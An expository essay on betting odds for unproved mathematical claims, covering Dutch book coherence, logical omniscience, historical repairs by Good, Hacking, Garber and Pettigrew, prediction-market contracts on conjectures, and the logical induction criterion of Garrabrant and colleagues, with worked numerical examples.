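# Betting odds on unproved mathematics: how a logical inductor sets its prices and when such odds are coherent

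## Why unproved mathematics is hard to bet on

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about a claim whose truth logic or computation already fixes but which someone has not yet worked out. For example, the 87,653rd digit of pi is fixed, and a computer can find it in a moment, but most people without a computer would put the chance that it is a 7 at about one in ten. It is hard to explain why that is a good answer, because the standard theory of probability rules it out.

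Mathematicians have similar uncertainty about much harder questions. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, recall being tempted to raise their confidence in the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2) when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, and they ask how large the increase should have been. Sometimes we can estimate a probability. The mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, points out that before anyone has tried dividing a very large number N by anything, a reasonable guess for the chance that it is prime is about 1/ln N. For a number near 10^100, this is roughly 1 in 230, even though the number is either prime or not.

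### Shares, prices and odds

Bets make such opinions precise. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 at which she will either buy or sell a share, and we read that price as her probability for the claim. If she buys a share in the digit claim at 10 cents, she gains 90 cents if the digit is a 7 and loses 10 cents if it is not. If she sells one at the same price, she receives 10 cents now and owes $1 if the digit is a 7.

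Odds express a price as the ratio of the buyer's possible gain to her possible loss. At a price of 25 cents, she could gain 75 cents or lose 25, so the odds are 3 to 1 against. In general, a price of p dollars corresponds to odds of (1 − p) to p against.

So what should a share in the digit claim cost someone who has not computed the digit? Ten cents looks right: there are ten possible digits and she knows of nothing that favours any of them. (Even this leans on an assumption. As Yuan notes, nobody has proved that pi is normal in base 10, which would mean, roughly, that every string of digits turns up in the long run as often as it would by chance.)

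### The laws of probability as rules for prices

A price for one claim puts limits on the prices of others. The usual laws of probability, restated for shares, are these:

- No share costs less than nothing.
- A share in a logical truth costs $1.
- If A and B cannot both be true, a share in "A or B" costs the price of A plus the price of B.

"A or not A" is a logical truth, and its two halves exclude each other, so the prices of A and not-A must add up to $1, and no price can exceed $1. If A implies B, then A and not-B cannot both be true, so a share in "A or not B" costs the price of A plus $1 minus the price of B. That total cannot exceed $1, so B must cost at least as much as A.

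The traditional argument for obeying these laws, which goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that a reasoner whose prices break them has agreed to lose money. Suppose she prices both the claim that the digit is a 7 and its negation at 60 cents. A counterparty (whoever is on the other side of the bet) sells her one share of each for a total of $1.20. Exactly one of the shares will pay $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever the digit is.

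| The digit is | Share in "it is a 7" | Share in "it is not a 7" | She paid | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a 7 | $1 | 0 | $1.20 | loses 20 cents |
| not a 7 | 0 | $1 | $1.20 | loses 20 cents |

She considered each purchase fair, but together they cost her 20 cents whatever the digit is, or $200 with a thousand shares of each. Had she priced both claims at 40 cents, the counterparty would have bought the pair from her for 80 cents, and she would have owed $1 on one of them.

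A set of bets like this, each acceptable at the quoted prices but losing money together however things turn out, is a Dutch book. Prices are coherent if they obey the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* works through a book against a violation of each law, and also gives the converse, which R. S. Lehman and John Kemeny proved independently in 1955: against prices that obey the laws, no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. (Both results need careful definitions of "bet" and "sure loss", and the step from prices to beliefs assumes a reasoner who will take either side of a bet at the price she quotes.)

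### Why a true digit claim must cost a dollar

The rule about implication forces the price of the digit claim to be either $0 or $1. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, whether or not the two facts are related, because a statement that cannot be false is implied by every statement. A share in "1 + 1 = 2" costs $1, and B must cost at least as much as A when A implies B, so a share in the digit claim must also cost $1, even before anyone has computed the digit. If the digit is not a 7, the same argument puts the negation at $1 and the digit claim at $0, so a price of 10 cents is incoherent in either case.

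The same argument applies to every theorem. Full coherence therefore requires logical omniscience, which means being certain of every logical truth, however long its shortest proof.

It might seem that a weaker second law would help. One version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers gives $1 only to tautologies, meaning sentences such as "A or not A" that come out true however one assigns true and false to their parts. The digit claim is no tautology. But a reasoner who does arithmetic at all will presumably price the axioms of arithmetic at $1, and a proof of the digit claim uses only finitely many axioms. Once those include the axioms of logic itself, which is how Garrabrant and colleagues set up their formal language, the sentence "if these axioms hold, the digit is a 7" is a tautology. The implication rule then carries the full dollar from the axioms to the digit. (Tautologies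 are no bargain either: a truth table for a formula with a hundred letters has 2^100 rows.)

The reasoner who quotes 10 cents is open to a Dutch book that consists of one bet. If the digit is a 7, the counterparty buys a share from her for 10 cents and collects $1. If it is not, the counterparty sells her a worthless share for 10 cents. In either case her loss is certain, because the digit has only one possible value.

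The counterparty needed to know nothing about pi to exploit the two 60-cent prices, but here must have computed the digit to know which side of the bet to take. The definition of a Dutch book treats the two cases alike, which seems to be a flaw in using it as a standard for people who have not finished thinking. It also favours the wrong sort of answer. Someone who quotes $0 on a hunch may turn out to be coherent, whereas someone who quotes 10 cents is certainly incoherent, although 10 cents is the price that fits what she knows.

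Her prices should still be coherent in some respects. Suppose she prices ten shares at 12 cents each, one for each digit that could stand in the 87,653rd place of pi. A counterparty who has never computed a digit of pi can sell her all ten for $1.20, and she will lose 20 cents because exactly one share will pay $1. Pricing each share at 10 cents would prevent this loss. She can tell that exactly one of the ten claims is true without knowing which, and her prices ought to reflect that.

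### Who noticed, and the first repair

The statistician I. J. Good (1950) described nearly this problem in *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence*, using the claim that the millionth figure of pi is a 7. The theorems of his system give the claim a probability of 1 or 0, but he wrote that about 1/10 is natural for someone who has to bet. His theory, "in common with most other theories", had to reject that judgment. He thought the problem mattered in practice, because chess players and applied mathematicians save time by relying on likely but unproved claims. Applied mathematicians, for instance, will assume that a convergent sequence is near its limit just because three successive terms are close together.

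Good proposed weakening his axiom that equivalent statements have the same probability, so that it applies only if "you have seen" that they are equivalent. A theorem then need not have probability 1 until the reasoner has proved it. If she finds a contradiction among her beliefs, they are unreasonable now, but they may have been reasonable before she found it.

That makes 10 cents permissible. It also seems to make 70 cents permissible, provided that the reasoner's other digit prices fit with it, since the new axiom doesn't determine which price to choose while the proof is missing. Garrabrant and colleagues make this complaint about later, similar proposals that suspend the implication rule until someone has proved the implication. A reasoner who prices the digit at 70 cents has broken no rule she could have been expected to notice, but if she does this for digit after digit, something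 is wrong with her method.

In *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967), the statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi must compute the digit to comply fully with the theory, even when the computation costs more than the prize is worth. He asked whether the theory could be amended to allow for that cost or whether any amendment would lead to paradox. The philosopher Ian Hacking took up the question and observed that the same difficulty arises for every logical consequence of what a person knows.

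### Looking and thinking

Ordinary probability theory deals with ignorance of facts one has not observed, but not with ignorance of the results of calculations one has not done. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the difference with an observer who knows what program a computer is running but is unsure of its output. She may be unsure because she does not know the input, which perhaps depends on a coin toss she did not see. Or she may know everything about the set-up and still be unsure, because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd or even and she has not done the calculation.

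Uncertainty about the coin is empirical. She has to look to find out how it landed, and Bayes' theorem then gives a rule for revising her probabilities. Her uncertainty about the digit is logical, which means she can remove it by thinking for long enough, but Bayes' theorem gives no rule for revising probabilities through thought alone. A coherent reasoner learns by coming to accept something she had not already priced at $1. She can't learn anything by working out digits of pi, because she priced every true claim about them at $1 from the beginning.

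Real bets usually involve both kinds of uncertainty. An engineer may be unsure what load a bridge will carry and what her equations imply about it. The digit claim is a useful example because it involves only the second kind.

### Proofs that arrive one day at a time

What counts as working out a mathematical claim depends on the choice of a formal language and axioms. The usual example is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. A sentence is provable if there is a proof of it from the axioms, refutable if there is a proof of its negation, and independent if there is neither. Digit claims are never independent, because computing the digit proves or refutes the claim. The standard example of an independent sentence is "Peano arithmetic is consistent" (given that the axioms are true of the whole numbers). It may be unknown whether an open conjecture is provable, refutable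 or independent.

According to a theorem that Yuan states and believes is due to Haim Gaifman, prices that put every sentence of a theory at $1 are coherent exactly when they come from a probability distribution over the theory's models, the mathematical structures in which all its axioms hold. The price of a sentence is then the probability that it is true in a model drawn from that distribution. A provable sentence is true in every model, so it costs $1. A coherent reasoner can therefore be unsure whether Peano arithmetic is consistent, because its axioms don't settle the question. But the axioms do settle each digit of pi, so the reasoner can't be unsure about a digit, although most people who bet on mathematics would like to be unsure about both.

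Deriving what follows from the axioms takes time, and Garrabrant and colleagues model this with a deductive process, a slow computable procedure that adds proved sentences to a list each day and never removes one. In their main example, the list on day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. They compare the process to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to a public database. Either the digit claim or its negation will eventually appear on the list, but an independent sentence and its negation never will. A conjecture missing from today's list may be independent or may just have a long proof.

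Alongside the list, the reasoner writes down her own prices each day and revises them over time. The prices have to be explicit because she may not yet believe everything she could infer. The paper's example is a sentence saying that the sum of a long row of ones is even. Anyone can check it, but only by taking the time to count. A reasoner who only copied the list would eventually be right about every theorem, but she would be no use to anyone who had to bet before the proof appeared. Useful prices anticipate the list. They are high on sentences that will later be proved, low on those that will later be refuted, and near 10 cents on a claim that a remote digit has a particular value, when nobody has a quick way to compute it.

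Garrabrant and colleagues propose keeping the betting test but restricting the opponents. They require only that no trader who works out each day's orders in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the day's number) can make unlimited profits while risking a limited sum. They call a computable sequence of daily price lists that passes this test a logical inductor, and they prove that one exists for every deductive process.

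## Stating the bet: what a share pays and when

A computer can settle a bet on the digit claim at once, so bettors don't have to ask when a share will pay. The timing matters a great deal for an open conjecture, because the bet may take decades to settle or may never settle.

Ordinary prediction markets, where people trade shares in claims about elections or sports results, mostly avoid the difficulty by choosing claims whose answer will come out. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on how such markets pay out, describes the usual arrangement. Someone reports the outcome, and each winning share then redeems for one unit of the money that traders put up, while each losing share becomes worthless. Two people who want to bet on the twin prime conjecture have to decide for themselves what will count as the outcome. They could write any of these contracts:

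- A truth contract pays $1 if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2.
- A proof contract pays $1 if and when someone proves this.
- A date contract pays $1 if someone proves it by the end of 2040.

### Proved by 2040, proved, and true

Suppose a number theorist who regards the conjecture as open divides up her probability like this (the numbers are invented):

| What happens | Her probability |
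|---|---|
| True, and someone proves it by the end of 2040 | 20% |
| True, and someone proves it after 2040 | 50% |
| True, but nobody ever proves it | 22% |
| False, and someone eventually refutes it | 5% |
| False, but nobody ever refutes it | 3% |

If we ignore the cost of waiting for the money, she should price the truth contract at 92 cents, the proof contract at 70 cents and the date contract at 20 cents. She would sell the date contract at 25 cents even though she is nearly sure that the conjecture is true. Anyone who took the 20 cents as her probability that the conjecture is true would badly misjudge her opinion.

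She values a contract that pays on refutation at 5 cents and the proof contract at 70 cents, for a total of 75 cents. The missing 25 cents reflects her 25% probability that nobody ever settles the question. Her prices are coherent even though they don't add up to $1, because "someone proves it" and "someone refutes it" are not negations of each other.

The two contracts' prices should also move on different news. The date contract is partly a bet on how many mathematicians work on the problem and with what tools, so a large grant for research on prime numbers would raise its price and hardly change the truth contract's. A count of twin primes that matched the predicted frequency up to some enormous number might mainly raise the truth contract's price, since it would bring a proof no nearer.

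Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024) observe in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* that when people use prediction markets for questions with no fixed way to resolve them, they often end up predicting whether someone will prove a sentence rather than whether it is true.

A contract that pays when a statement is proved also has to name its axioms, because the usual axioms of set theory prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, while Peano arithmetic itself leaves this open. *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) gives a test for whether two contracts are the same bet: there should be no clear, realistic scenario in which they would resolve differently. Contracts that name different axioms can fail this test. Contracts that name different judges can fail it too, because referees may accept a flawed proof that a proof-checking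 program would reject, and the contract judged by referees would then pay the wrong side.

For some conjectures, a truth contract can be written without needing anyone who can tell when the conjecture is true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of a bet that Bob is immortal, in which the seller pays the holder $1 immediately and the holder must return it if Bob dies. The same contract works for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The holder gets her dollar on the first day and gives it back if anyone finds an even number above 2 that isn't. If the conjecture is true, she keeps the dollar for good, whether or not anyone proves it.

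This doesn't work for twin primes, because neither finding another pair nor going a long stretch without one settles whether there are infinitely many.

### Valuing a share that nobody has settled

One response is to settle the bet without an outside answer. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes a market in which a share pays its closing price and every trade has a fixed chance of being the last. It also reports that researchers ran an ordinary market on whether psychology experiments would replicate, then paid traders at the final prices because the replications took far longer than expected. No participating psychologist objected, but they had traded in the belief that the replications would decide their payoffs, so this is no evidence that the closing-price rule works when traders know about it in advance. A trader who knows the rule profits by predicting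 other traders, so the truth of the conjecture matters to her only as far as it affects their trades.

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with an informal picture of the proof contract, in which whoever sold a share must pay $1 if and when the deductive process lists its sentence. They call this picture "illustrative but incomplete". If it were the whole rule, prices would measure provability. Shares in an independent sentence and in its negation would never pay, so both would be worth nothing, although their prices ought to add up to $1.

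The definition therefore uses plausible worlds to value a trader's holdings without waiting for payment. A plausible world assigns true or false to every sentence, following the rules for "and", "or" and "not" and agreeing with everything on the list so far. In a given world, a trader's holdings are worth her cash, plus $1 for each share she holds in a sentence that is true there, minus $1 for each share she has sold in such a sentence. This value can differ between plausible worlds, and the whole range matters.

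A trader who holds one share in A and one in not-A has exactly $1 in every plausible world from the first day, before anything is proved. If the trader instead holds one share in each of the ten possible values of a digit of pi, the total is uncertain at first. The rules for "and", "or" and "not" alone allow plausible worlds where all ten claims are true and others where none is, so the shares could be worth anything from $0 to $10. Once the list contains a proof that exactly one of the claims is true, the ten shares are worth $1 in every plausible world, even if nobody has computed the digit.

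(There are infinitely many sentences, but the valuation is still computable. One only has to check the finitely many that bear on the holdings and on the day's list.)

Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which no share ever pays on proof. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but prove neither A nor B. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents and 10 shares of B at 30 cents, for $2 + $3 = $5.

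| World | Her shares are worth | Less the $5 she paid | After the proof of "A or B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | +$15 | still plausible |
| only A true | $10 | +$5 | still plausible |
| only B true | $10 | +$5 | still plausible |
| neither true | $0 | −$5 | ruled out |

Before the proof she might have lost everything. Afterwards her shares are worth at least $10 in every remaining world, so she is at least $5 ahead and will stay ahead even though neither A nor B ever appears on the list. Under a pure proof contract she would have paid $5 for shares that never pay anything. If the prices stayed the same, she could repeat the purchase and gain without limit. A logical inductor's prices must prevent this kind of exploitation.

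This gain is useful to her even if nobody ever hands over the money, because it lets her place more bets. In the algorithm, as Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh describe it, a trader may place an order only if she could cover it in every plausible world. If she started with $5 and spent it all on A and B, her worst case is zero, so she can risk nothing more. The proof of "A or B" raises her worst case to $10, which she can stake on other sentences.

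If the axioms prove or refute a sentence, a logical inductor's price for it eventually approaches $1 or $0, and the difference between pricing proof and pricing truth disappears. If the sentence is independent of the axioms, the limiting price measures how much weight the market gives to completions of the axioms in which the sentence holds. That price can stay below $1 even if the sentence is true of the ordinary whole numbers, so it isn't exactly a price for either proof or truth. Someone who wants to price provability can do so separately, because "The twin prime conjecture has a proof of at most a billion characters" is itself a sentence of arithmetic, with its own share and price.

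### Betting on a game

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh want to bet on sentences without relying on a set of axioms to settle them. A share in a false sentence can be worth $1 every day if each day's value comes from checking the sentence on a limited range of numbers, first up to 100, then up to 101 and so on. Their example is in effect the claim that some whole number is at least as large as every whole number. The claim is false, but it is true among the numbers up to 100, because 100 is the largest, and the same happens at every later stage.

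Once the market includes all sentences with four alternating layers of "there is" and "for all", provably no computable rule can value the shares so that each value approaches $1 if its sentence is true and $0 if it is false.

They propose instead that traders should buy the right to play a game, adapted from one the logician Jaakko Hintikka used to explain what such sentences mean. The holder of the share is the Verifier and her opponent is the Falsifier. If the sentence begins "there is an x", the Verifier names a finite set of numbers, and her share becomes a share in the claim that at least one of them satisfies the rest of the sentence. If it begins "for all x", the Falsifier names the set, and her share becomes a share in the claim that all of them do. The players continue until a calculation can decide the remaining claim. In financial terms, "there is" gives the holder an option to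 exchange her share for another, and "for all" obliges her to accept an exchange her opponent chooses.

The twin prime conjecture is that for every x there is a y greater than x such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

1. The Verifier buys a share for 92 cents.
2. The sentence begins "for all x", so the Falsifier moves. He names 1,000. (He could name several numbers, but it would not help him, because a pair above the largest is above the others too.) The share is now in the claim that there is a suitable y above 1,000.
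3. The Verifier names 1,001 and 1,019. The share is now in the claim that 1,001 and 1,003 are both prime or 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime.
4. A calculation decides. 1,001 is 7 × 11 × 13, but 1,019 and 1,021 are both prime. The Verifier collects $1 and has made 8 cents.

If the Falsifier had named a much larger number, the other player could have tested one candidate after another until she found a pair. If the conjecture is true, this search always ends, so a simple program wins every game for her without a proof. If it is false, there is a last pair, and a Falsifier who names a number beyond it cannot lose, even without a proof.

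Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh then set up a market among programs that trade these shares and play the games. They prove that the price of a sentence approaches $1 if the Verifier has a computable strategy that beats every computable strategy of the Falsifier, and approaches $0 if the Falsifier has such a strategy. So the price of the twin prime conjecture should approach $1 if the conjecture is true and $0 if it is false, even if it is independent of Peano arithmetic. A logical inductor over Peano arithmetic would not achieve this for an independent sentence.

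For some sentences, the advantage goes the other way. Consider the claim that for every program there is a number t such that the program either stops within t steps or never stops. Peano arithmetic proves this, so a logical inductor's price for it approaches $1. But to be sure of winning the game, the Verifier would need to compute a large enough t for any program the Falsifier names. That would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. The Falsifier has no sure win either, since some t is large enough for whatever program he names. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh acknowledge that they have shown only that the price converges in such cases, not what value it approaches.

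The game may also never end, because a player can pass while working out a move and the rules set no deadline. If the conjecture is false, a Verifier who faces a number beyond the last twin prime pair can keep passing forever. The convergence proof seems to assume that the other side eventually moves. A deadline would fix this but would make the price depend on how fast the players can compute. The Falsifier can write down a number with a trillion digits far more easily than the Verifier can find twin primes above it, so even someone certain that the conjecture is true might pay very little for the share. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh recognise that one side's moves may be harder than the other's, and suggest a separate market in players so that traders can allow for the difference.

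### The case against the logical inductor's contract

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh make three objections to the market of Garrabrant and colleagues. One is that it leaves out the structure of "there is" and "for all", and so doesn't relate the price of "some number has property P" to the prices of "1 has P", "2 has P" and so on. This seems too strong as stated. If the axioms include those of first-order logic, they prove that "3 has P" implies "some number has P". Whenever the axioms prove that one statement implies another, a logical inductor's limiting price for the second is at least as high as its limiting price for the first.

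The limiting prices can lack a stronger property, which is that the price of "some number has P" equals the limit of the prices of "some number up to n has P" as n grows. It is hard to fault logical inductors in particular for this, because, as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, no computable method can both have coherent limiting prices and become certain of each true generalisation as it processes all the instances. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh concede that the limiting prices in their own market lack the stronger property too.

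They also object that a logical inductor depends on a particular theory and cannot explain why anyone should trust it. They would like to justify that trust by showing that formal theories make a lot of money on the market. This objection mostly stands. By definition, whatever the chosen axioms prove is eventually true in every plausible world, so no trader can get rich by doubting the axioms. In the game, by contrast, only bets on calculations pay out, and a theory gains influence only by helping traders win.

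Garrabrant and colleagues suggest, contrary to the remaining objection, that the approach extends readily beyond formal logic, since the basic sentences could describe the bits of a webcam image, or some could describe the image and others arithmetic. They leave the details to later work.

### What thirty years of waiting does to a price

At 3% annual interest, 41 cents in the bank grows to about $1 in 30 years, because 1/1.03^30 is about 0.41. So a share that is certain to pay $1 in 30 years is worth about 41 cents today.

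Suppose everyone knows that a conjecture will be settled in exactly 30 years, and a reasoner is 90% sure it is true. If money in the bank earns 3% a year, she should pay about 37 cents for a share in the conjecture and 4 cents for a share in its negation. A counterparty who buys both from her for 41 cents is certain to collect $1. This is not a Dutch book, because he has to wait 30 years for the dollar and could have had the same dollar by leaving his 41 cents in the bank.

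Here we can recover her belief by dividing the share's value, 37 cents, by the combined value of that share and a share in the negation, 41 cents, which gives 90%. This stops working if a proof and a refutation would arrive at different times. If a proof would take 30 years but a refutation only 10, the share in the negation is worth about 7.4 cents, and the same calculation gives 83%, even though her belief is still 90%.

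Waiting distorts prices differently on an exchange where a share in a claim and a share in its negation must together cost $1, because the two prices cannot both fall. Economist Writing Every Day's *Long-Run Prediction Markets Just Got More Accurate* notes that traders can bid shares in candidates with no chance of winning an election up to 4 or 5 cents, because betting against them earns at most 4 or 5% over a year and a savings account pays about as much with less risk. If the wait were 30 years, even someone certain that a claim was false would pay no more than 41 cents for a share in its negation, so the claim could trade at 59 cents without giving her any reason to bet against it.

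Major platforms now pay interest on the money tied up in such bets. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, tested this policy by simulating markets with language models as traders. The bets lasted either four days or two years, with or without interest. Prices were less accurate for the longer bets, but the bias was only 0.72 percentage points, well below earlier estimates. This is weak evidence about how people would trade with their own money, and mathematical questions often stay open for much longer than two years.

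The definition of a logical inductor ignores interest, so a dollar on day 1 counts the same as a dollar on day 10 million when a trader's purchases and sales are added up. A trader who pays 90 cents for a share in a future theorem gains 10 cents no matter when the proof arrives, so delay alone gives her no reason to offer less.

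## Choosing a test that a limited reasoner's prices can pass

Anyone who has missed a theorem fails de Finetti's Dutch book test. To make a Dutch book, the bookie needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner does not, a point that *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) attributes to the philosopher Ellery Eells (1990). A mathematician who has proved ten thousand theorems therefore fails the test, as does someone who has proved none.

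A better test would let a reasoner pass after a finite amount of thought but still rule out prices that are foolish given what she knows. Good's amended axiom meets the first requirement because it applies only to equivalences she has seen. It fails the second because she could still quote 70 cents for claim after claim about remote digits.

### Worlds the reasoner has not ruled out

Hacking's repair, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), changes what counts as a sure loss. In de Finetti's argument, a loss is sure if it happens in every logically possible world. In Hacking's alternative, which Pettigrew develops in *Logical ignorance and logical learning* (2020), it must happen in every "personally possible" world. These are the worlds that the reasoner has not yet ruled out by observation or any kind of thought. If she has not computed the 87,653rd digit of pi, both the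 worlds where it is a 7 and the worlds where it isn't are personally possible for her, although one of these groups contradicts arithmetic. A price of 10 cents for a bet on 7 loses money in only one of the two groups, so it passes the test.

Pettigrew prefers this test because he takes being rational to mean doing the best one can, as judged from one's own limited perspective. Someone who has not done a long calculation makes no error of reason by missing a better choice that only the calculation would reveal.

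He uses three sentences to show how the rules become stricter as a person learns some logic. We can adapt his example to digits. A reasoner prices A, "the digit is a 7", and B, "the digit is a 3", at 10 cents each. She also has to price C, a long formula she has not read closely.

| What she has worked out | Worlds left | Prices she may set for C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about how the sentences are related | 8 | $0 to $1 |
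| C says "A or B" | 4 | 10 to 20 cents |
| C says "A or B", and A and B exclude each other | 3 | exactly 20 cents |

Suppose she has read C but still quotes 5 cents for it. A counterparty can buy C from her for 5 cents and sell her A for 10. C pays whenever A does, so he gains at least 5 cents, and this time she could have foreseen the loss.

In *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, Sinan Dogramaci (2018) worries that a rule like this is empty, because for any claim, somebody might have failed to rule it out. Pettigrew replies that the rule requires different things of different people. He has proved many times that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", so he must be certain of it, even if a beginner need not be.

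Dogramaci also considers an argument for keeping omniscience. Every logical consequence in first-order logic follows by a chain of simple steps, and each step seems obligatory. If a reasoner must take every step, she must accept every consequence. Hacking's test avoids this because it requires her to be certain only of what she has worked out. But the test seems too lenient on lazy reasoners, because someone who never thinks never rules anything out. Pettigrew responds with Good's 1967 theorem that, roughly, free information never makes a decision worse in expectation. He uses it to work out when someone deserves criticism for not having thought harder. He still requires omniscience of ideal agents who have no limits on computation or storage.

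The reasoner can use this to decide when to compute the digit, but not what to charge if she doesn't, and a price of 70 cents still passes. Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, complain that some proposals in this literature merely replace logical omniscience with a different idealisation, while others leave the agent with no logical ability at all. Hacking's test risks the second problem when the reasoner has worked out very little.

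### Putting a price on "H entails E"

Daniel Garber came to the problem from the history of science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. A coherent reasoner couldn't have gained any confidence this way, because she was already certain of the anomaly and, being logically omniscient, would have known what the theory implied about Mercury as soon as she considered it. Garber's *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) concludes that scientists in such cases gain confidence by discovering a logical relation between theory and evidence. Garber thought it absurd to treat ignorance of logic as worse than ignorance of fact. He wrote that not knowing the smallest prime above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how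 many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

His remedy, as Pettigrew presents it, is to give the sentence "H entails E" a price of its own, where H is the theory and E the evidence. Suppose a scientist is certain of E and divides her probability like this (the numbers are invented):

| | H entails E | H does not entail E |
|---|---|---|
| H is true | 25% | 15% |
| H is false | 15% | 45% |

At first H costs 25 + 15 = 40 cents. When she proves that H entails E, she updates on the proof by the ordinary rule for learning from evidence. She discards the right-hand column, which raises the price of H to 25/(25 + 15), or 62.5 cents.

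Pettigrew objects that this covers only some logical learning. The scientist must already understand that if H is true and entails E, then E is true. If she doesn't, none of the sentences she has priced expresses what she needs to learn, and adding one that does would create new worlds for her to rule out. He therefore lets her rule out worlds without first pricing a sentence that describes them.

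Garrabrant and colleagues credit Eells with finding flaws in both Hacking's solution and Garber's arguments. Like Eells and Hacking, they look for a weaker ban on Dutch books. They complain that such proposals give no guidance before the proof arrives, and the same is true of Garber's method. It explains how to get from 40 cents to 62.5 in the example, but any other four percentages that add up to 100 would have been just as acceptable.

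### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues test a whole history of prices instead of one day's list. They define a market as a computable sequence of daily price lists, each giving every sentence a price between 0 and 1.

A trading strategy for day n is a finite list of orders. Each order pairs a sentence with a formula for the number of shares to buy, where a negative number means a sale. The formula can use any prices up to and including those of day n, so the size of an order can depend on the price at which the trader will buy. The size must vary continuously with the prices, which matters when computing them. A trader is a sequence of these strategies, one per day. A trader is efficient if a program can write out the strategy for day n in time polynomial in n.

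For example, one trader compares the prices of A and "not not A". If A costs 40 cents and "not not A" costs 45, her formulas set the order size equal to the price gap in dollars, 0.05. She buys 0.05 shares of A for 2 cents and sells 0.05 shares of "not not A" for 2.25 cents. The two holdings cancel in every plausible world, so she keeps a quarter of a cent without needing to know what A means.

A trader's net worth in a plausible world takes in all her trades so far, with each share worth $1 if its sentence is true there. The paper gives this example of one day's orders:

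| Sentence | Price | Order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 = 2 | 90 cents | buy 4 |
| 1 + 1 ≠ 2 | 5 cents | sell 3 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 |

The trader pays $3.60 for her purchases and receives 15 cents and 98 cents from her sales, so she has spent $2.47 net. Until the list of proved sentences includes "1 + 1 = 2", there are plausible worlds where it is false and Goldbach's conjecture is true. In those worlds her purchases are worthless and she owes $4 on her sales, so she loses $6.47 in total. After the proof, her worst case is that Goldbach's conjecture is true, which leaves her with a profit of $4 − $1 − $2.47 = 53 cents. If the conjecture is false, her profit is $1.53.

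A trader's plausible net worth is the set of all such values, for every day and every world that is plausible on that day. In symbols, if T₁, T₂ and so on are her trades and W(T) is the value of T in world W, the set is

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, …, and W is plausible on day n }.

The trader exploits the market if this set is bounded below but not above. A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a given deductive process if no efficient trader exploits it.

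### A price stuck at 50 cents

Suppose a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, forever, and a trader buys one share a day. Garrabrant and colleagues use this case to introduce exploitation. If the proof appears on day 10, her position develops like this:

| Day | Worst plausible net worth | Best plausible net worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 9 | −$4.50 | +$4.50 |
| 10 (proof) | +$5 | +$5 |
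| 100 | +$50 | +$50 |
| 1,000 | +$500 | +$500 |

Before the proof, each purchase puts another 50 cents at risk. From day 10, no plausible world makes the sentence false, so her risk stops growing, while every new share adds 50 cents to her net worth. Her net worth across plausible worlds never falls below −$4.50 and has no upper limit, so she exploits the market. If the proof had taken until day t, she would have risked less than t/2 dollars, which is still finite.

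The same purchases would not exploit a market that priced an independent sentence at 50 cents. There would always be a plausible world where the sentence is false, so her worst-case loss would grow by 50 cents a day without limit.

To keep this trader from exploiting the market, the price has to rise toward $1 fast enough after the proof, though it doesn't have to reach $1 that day. Each day she gains the price's shortfall from $1. If the shortfalls after the proof are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, she never gains more than another $1 in total. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the price still approaches $1, but the sum of the shortfalls grows without limit, so she exploits the market.

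### What kinds of loss are acceptable

The criterion relaxes de Finetti's test in two ways. Prices fail it only if an efficient trader can make unlimited gains at limited risk. In de Finetti's test, the bookie may know anything, and a sure loss of even one cent counts as failure.

Dropping either relaxation would make the test too hard. Suppose the reasoner failed whenever an efficient trader made a sure profit. If the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, then some very short program has that fact written into it and can buy shares at 10 cents without calculating anything. Such a program exists for every logical fact, so limiting the traders' computing time would not help the reasoner. The reasoner can still pass the actual test, because the program's profits level off once the proof appears and the price approaches $1.

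If instead only unlimited gains counted, but traders could take as long as they liked over each day's orders, no computable market could pass. Consider the sentence "this sentence costs less than 50 cents on day n". A trader can run the market's own program to find out the price. If it is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and she buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and she sells one. Either way she gains at least 50 cents. She can repeat this forever, and if she waits for the proof that settles each bet before making the next, she never has more than 50 cents at risk.

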